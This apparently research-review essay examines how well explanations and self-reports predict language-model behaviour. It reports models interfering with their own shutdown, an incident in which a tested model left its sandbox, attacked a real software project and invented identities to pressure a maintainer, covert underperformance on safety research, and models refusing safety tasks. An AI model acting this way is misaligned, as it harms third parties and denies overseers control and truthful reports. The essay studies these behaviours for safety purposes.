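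Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, or roughly one more correct forecast in a hundred. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But the replacements still achieved normalised gains of 28% to 33%, so most of the benefit came from information another model could supply.

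Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to stay on course, explaining that it would avoid active intervention when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

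Anyone who assumed GPT-5.2 was following its stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly. The explanation that it prefers to spare women fits both choices, but probably only someone who had already seen them would propose it. Testing this explanation would require new dilemmas, including some in which the men outnumber the women and sparing the women means staying on course.

Explanations seem to help people less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that needed some general knowledge. Reading GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

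Such a change could make forecasts score worse under the Brier rule. Suppose the volunteers' confidence amounted to a probability of 0.65 for their chosen answer without the explanation and 0.9 with it. Their average penalty would rise from 0.24 to 0.30, which is worse than if they had given 0.5 every time. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction after reading a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the follow-up question.

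The language models that made the same kind of predictions gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. They could also decline to infer an answer, so part of the gain may come from declining less often. On the questions that both the volunteers and a language model judged, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time. Results from language-model forecasters are therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation helps people.

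### Information about the model or about the task

An explanation may help a forecaster because it contains facts about the task, even if it contains nothing specific to the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this with three small models answering questions about Wikipedia passages. Explanations written after the answer raised a predictor's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24.

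The researchers then gave the predictor one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 8B improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. In one example, the reasoning included the observation that the passage never mentioned a certain office, so the predictor could infer how any careful reader would answer a question about when the office opened.

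A goal ascription such as "the model wants to answer correctly" can seem to predict a model's behaviour well when the forecaster's success comes entirely from knowing the right answer. Cases where the model makes surprising mistakes are a harder test of the ascription.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for such mistakes in real conversations and used an AI agent to investigate their causes. In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program with a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but didn't mark the ends of the range. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30.

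A forecaster who assumed that Gemma wanted to explain the program and could follow its arithmetic would not have expected the names to matter. A forecaster using the next-token account could have predicted that they would, because "max" and "min" usually mark the ends of a range in the code that models learn from. The other investigations also ended with specific edits and measured results, so Karvonen and colleagues could turn them into a forecasting test. A predictor read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points.

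Some predictors could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words, which gave them partial information about the mechanism. None of the tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone, even when the researchers changed the predictor, the settings or the tool instructions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions explicitly identified the first as the cause of the second for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

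Training was more successful. Models trained on the results of these experiments got better at predicting how edits would change their own answers, including on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour had mixed results.

### Asking a model what it would do

Developers would find it convenient to ask a model how it will behave in situations they can't test. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such self-reports with several other forecasts, and is the closest study yet to the three-way contest. It covered 12 models and nine kinds of behaviour, including giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, misusing tools and lying under pressure. For each kind, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model showed the behaviour under different conditions, such as questions on different school subjects.

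They scored a forecast by its correlation with the measured rates, which shows how well it tracks which conditions produce more of the behaviour.

| Source of the forecast | Information available | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
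| Another model acting as an analyst | The same record of behaviour | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | No answers from the model itself | 0.53 |

Models predicted behaviour better when they saw the test questions or their own record, but being asked about themselves didn't help. A model's answers predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.27. Models' estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned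 from text, plus a bias in their own favour.

Other models' behaviour was a strong predictor, but using it this way is a base-rate forecast, and it worked best where models behave alike. For example, most models find the same school subjects hard, and the correlation on that evaluation was 0.83. On one evaluation of whether agents follow a company's policies, models differed so much that the correlation was −0.09. A good description of one model's goals could help most in cases like this, but the models' self-reports on that evaluation had a correlation of only 0.01.

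Blandfort and Pawar did not give anyone a written description of a model's goals, and most of their forecasts were about rates, not single actions. Correlation also doesn't measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. A forecaster who put every rate 30 points too low could still have a correlation of 1, but the Brier rule would penalise the error.

Their finding seems to conflict with the evidence for private knowledge in Mayne and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different tasks. A model explaining one answer may still have some trace of how it reached that answer. To report how often it gives in to users, it would need to know how it behaves across many conversations, and ordinary training does little to teach it this. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to report it, but the training also changed the behaviour,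 so the reports were partly out of date.

Self-reports can predict a model's behaviour better when the questions are specific. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire. One measured broad personality traits, such as agreeableness, and the other asked about attitudes and intentions towards a particular behaviour, such as turning over cards cautiously in a gambling game. The researchers varied the prompt and sampling settings and checked whether a model's behaviour changed along with its self-reports.

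The broad traits predicted almost nothing. The specific questions did much better, but often only when the model answered them in the same conversation as the task:

| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting its confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Agreeing with others under social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
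| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For social pressure, answering the questionnaire changed the models' behaviour. Models tended to adopt a policy after evaluating it, so their answers worked partly as an instruction. When models answered in a separate conversation, their self-reports stayed fairly similar but their behaviour changed. Only two of the 11 models then kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour.

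Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses in both kinds of conversation. Someone who took the stated goal literally would have predicted the wrong direction, but a forecaster who had seen the earlier results could have predicted fairly well by expecting the opposite of what the models reported.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models characters to play. This generally made their self-reports more consistent across conversations, but not better predictors of behaviour. A chatbot given a cautious personality may therefore consistently describe itself as cautious while taking the same risks as before.

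### Why models interfered with their own shutdown

Explanations of surprising behaviour are often harder to test than self-reports, because people propose them after seeing the behaviour. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities and behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer would shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could continue. In an early set of tests, OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs. Some models interfered even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

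One explanation was that the models wanted to stay in operation. Another was that training had given them a strong drive to finish tasks. A third was that they were trying to follow instructions but couldn't tell whether the maths or the shutdown should come first. All three fit the first results, but they lead to different forecasts when the conditions change:

| Explanation | The prompt clearly puts shutdown before the task | The prompt warns that the model will be gone for good | The shutdown comes after the task |
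|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Interference continues | Interference increases | Interference continues |
| Drive to finish the task | Interference continues if the drive is stronger than the instruction | No change | No interference |
| Unclear instructions | Interference stops | No change | No interference |

A team at Google DeepMind tested these forecasts with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers early. Gemini complied in 7% of runs when nothing in the prompt mentioned shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt asked it to allow shutdown. The team then edited the prompt to make clear that this instruction took priority over all others, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs.

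The team had read Gemini's reasoning before writing the new instruction, so this result was partly fitted to Gemini. To check for that, they tested the same wording on o3 and o4-mini, and neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The explanation based on unclear instructions therefore correctly forecast new behaviour.

The team also told the models that they would be wiped and replaced, which made no difference under the clarified instructions. When the shutdown came after the maths problems, all three models complied every time. Both results count against a strong desire to survive, but they fit either of the other explanations. A drive to finish the task could also explain the effect of the clarified instruction, if the drive was weak enough for the instruction to override.

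Palisade's larger study gave less support to the idea that unclear instructions were the whole cause. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown. Clearer and stronger instructions changed how often this happened, but some models still interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

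That result contradicts the simplest version of the explanation, that a model complies once it knows what the user wants. A defender could reply that the wording was still unclear. The Google DeepMind team found that some of Palisade's earlier clarified prompts worked less well in its environment than the team's own prompts. But if "unclear" just means "did not stop the interference", no result could count against the explanation. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking independent readers to rate how clear each prompt is, then checking whether the ratings predict the models' behaviour.

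Palisade found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. None of the three explanations predicted this. Schlatter and colleagues call it surprising, since one would expect models to give developers' instructions at least as much weight as users'. The models also differed greatly, so a forecaster would have done better with each model's past record than with a general claim about what AI systems want.

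### What the shutdown results show

The two teams disagree less than they appear to. A Palisade researcher wrote that the organisation had never attributed the behaviour to a general desire to survive, and that both sides thought it came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. But Palisade had found that the Google DeepMind team's instruction did not stop the interference in every model. The researcher added that people who search long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so finding one does not explain why the behaviour occurs.

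Palisade's own evidence for self-preservation is mixed. In its 2025 tests, warning models that they would never run again substantially increased interference in all the models that received the warning, as self-preservation predicts. But the warning was so unrealistic that the models may have treated the situation as fiction. The Google DeepMind team saw no such effect when it told the model in the prompt that shutdown took priority. A preference for staying in operation that is weak enough for a clear instruction to override would fit both results, but nobody seems to have proposed its strength in advance, so this explanation is fitted to the data.

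Other researchers disagreed about whether the distinction matters. Some argued that any system with a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task otherwise. On this view, a model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, since it can work out that reason in each conversation. Others replied that a goal from the prompt is much less worrying than one a model brings to every conversation, because people can limit the first kind by changing the prompt.

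One possible test was to add a general statement that the model's real goal is to do what the user intends, without mentioning shutdown. Both sides expected the interference to continue, one because the model would still put its task first, and the other because the model wouldn't know what the user intended in such an odd situation. Neither result would therefore separate their explanations. A better test would state the user's intention about some other kind of interruption and see whether the model applied it to shutdown.

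Another commenter proposed an explanation based on training rather than a lasting goal. Developers reward reasoning models for solving problems, so the commenter suggested that the models behave as if someone were about to grade their work. The commenter then wrote a prompt under which a model would earn points for allowing the shutdown once it had received notice. With that prompt, telling the model that it would never run again did not noticeably increase interference with the shutdown.

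The commenter repeatedly revised the prompt while testing two of the models, so the prompt was fitted to them and their results are weaker evidence than those for the other models. Even so, the commenter's account led to a specific new prediction without assuming that the models wanted to survive, and it is the kind of account that the second group in a forecasting contest would receive.

Researchers predicted long before these experiments that capable systems would resist shutdown to achieve their objectives. Some did, but the researchers had not predicted which models would resist, how often, or how much the wording would matter. Palisade's 2025 tests included Claude models that never resisted, and a forecaster who gave every model a high probability of resisting would have received a large Brier penalty for those.

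### An attack on a real project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests deliberately give the model internet access and turn off some safety filters. The model left the simulated network it was supposed to attack, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, but no harm resulted.

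*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) tested an obvious explanation, that the model thought everything was part of the simulation. The researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far and let it continue. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If the explanation were right, this should have made the model stop, but the attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked the model separately whether attacking would be harmful, it often agreed that it would.

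The result fits a model that puts its task above avoiding harm. But the edit may have failed to change the belief the model acted on. According to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express, the model justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated, and never mistook simulated targets for real ones. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards whatever conclusion lets the model carry on.

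AISI drew this conclusion from the replays, so the replays can't independently test it. Anthropic had given it some earlier support by describing biased reasoning and recklessness in its September assessment of four other incidents. Someone who applied that description to the replays might well have predicted that the edit would have little effect, but nobody seems to have published such a forecast. A new test could use a task that the model can finish only if it treats a person as real. Motivated reasoning predicts that the model would readily accept that the person is real, while a fixed belief that everything is simulated predicts that it would not.

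Whatever the explanation, it does not apply equally to all models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, although they said more often that they were in a test. A model's belief that it is in a test is therefore not enough to predict an attack.

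### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI's case concerns how well a model does its work, which Zhou and Ackerman could not predict from ranked preferences. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. The company then tested the model on matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when the prompt presented it as research on making AI more capable.

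A lack of ability is an unlikely explanation because the two versions were matched, so ability alone should produce the same score on both. A forecast based on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would also have failed, because that model showed almost no gap. The suspicion that GPT-6 Astra was holding back on safety research was based on what staff had seen before the comparison, and it correctly predicted which score would be lower.

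OpenAI later found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial precedent. It found that some Claude models often refused safety research tasks and gave their concerns as the reason. A forecaster who knew this might have expected GPT-6 Astra to object too, but probably by refusing openly rather than by doing worse work without saying so.

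To test the ethical explanation, researchers could take a new set of tasks and have people who haven't seen the scores rate how objectionable each one is. If ethical doubts cause the drop, it should be large on the objectionable tasks and close to zero on harmless safety work, such as fixing a fault in a monitoring program. If the model avoids anything labelled "safety research", the drop should appear on both kinds of task. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning.

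Even a correct account of this behaviour would barely improve forecasts of single items. Someone who expected no gap and gave every safety item a 16% chance of completion would have an average Brier penalty of 0.0936. Someone who knew the true rate of 10% would have a penalty of 0.09, which is 4% lower. Knowing the true rate would matter far more to a company planning a thousand such items, which would then expect about 100 completions instead of 160.
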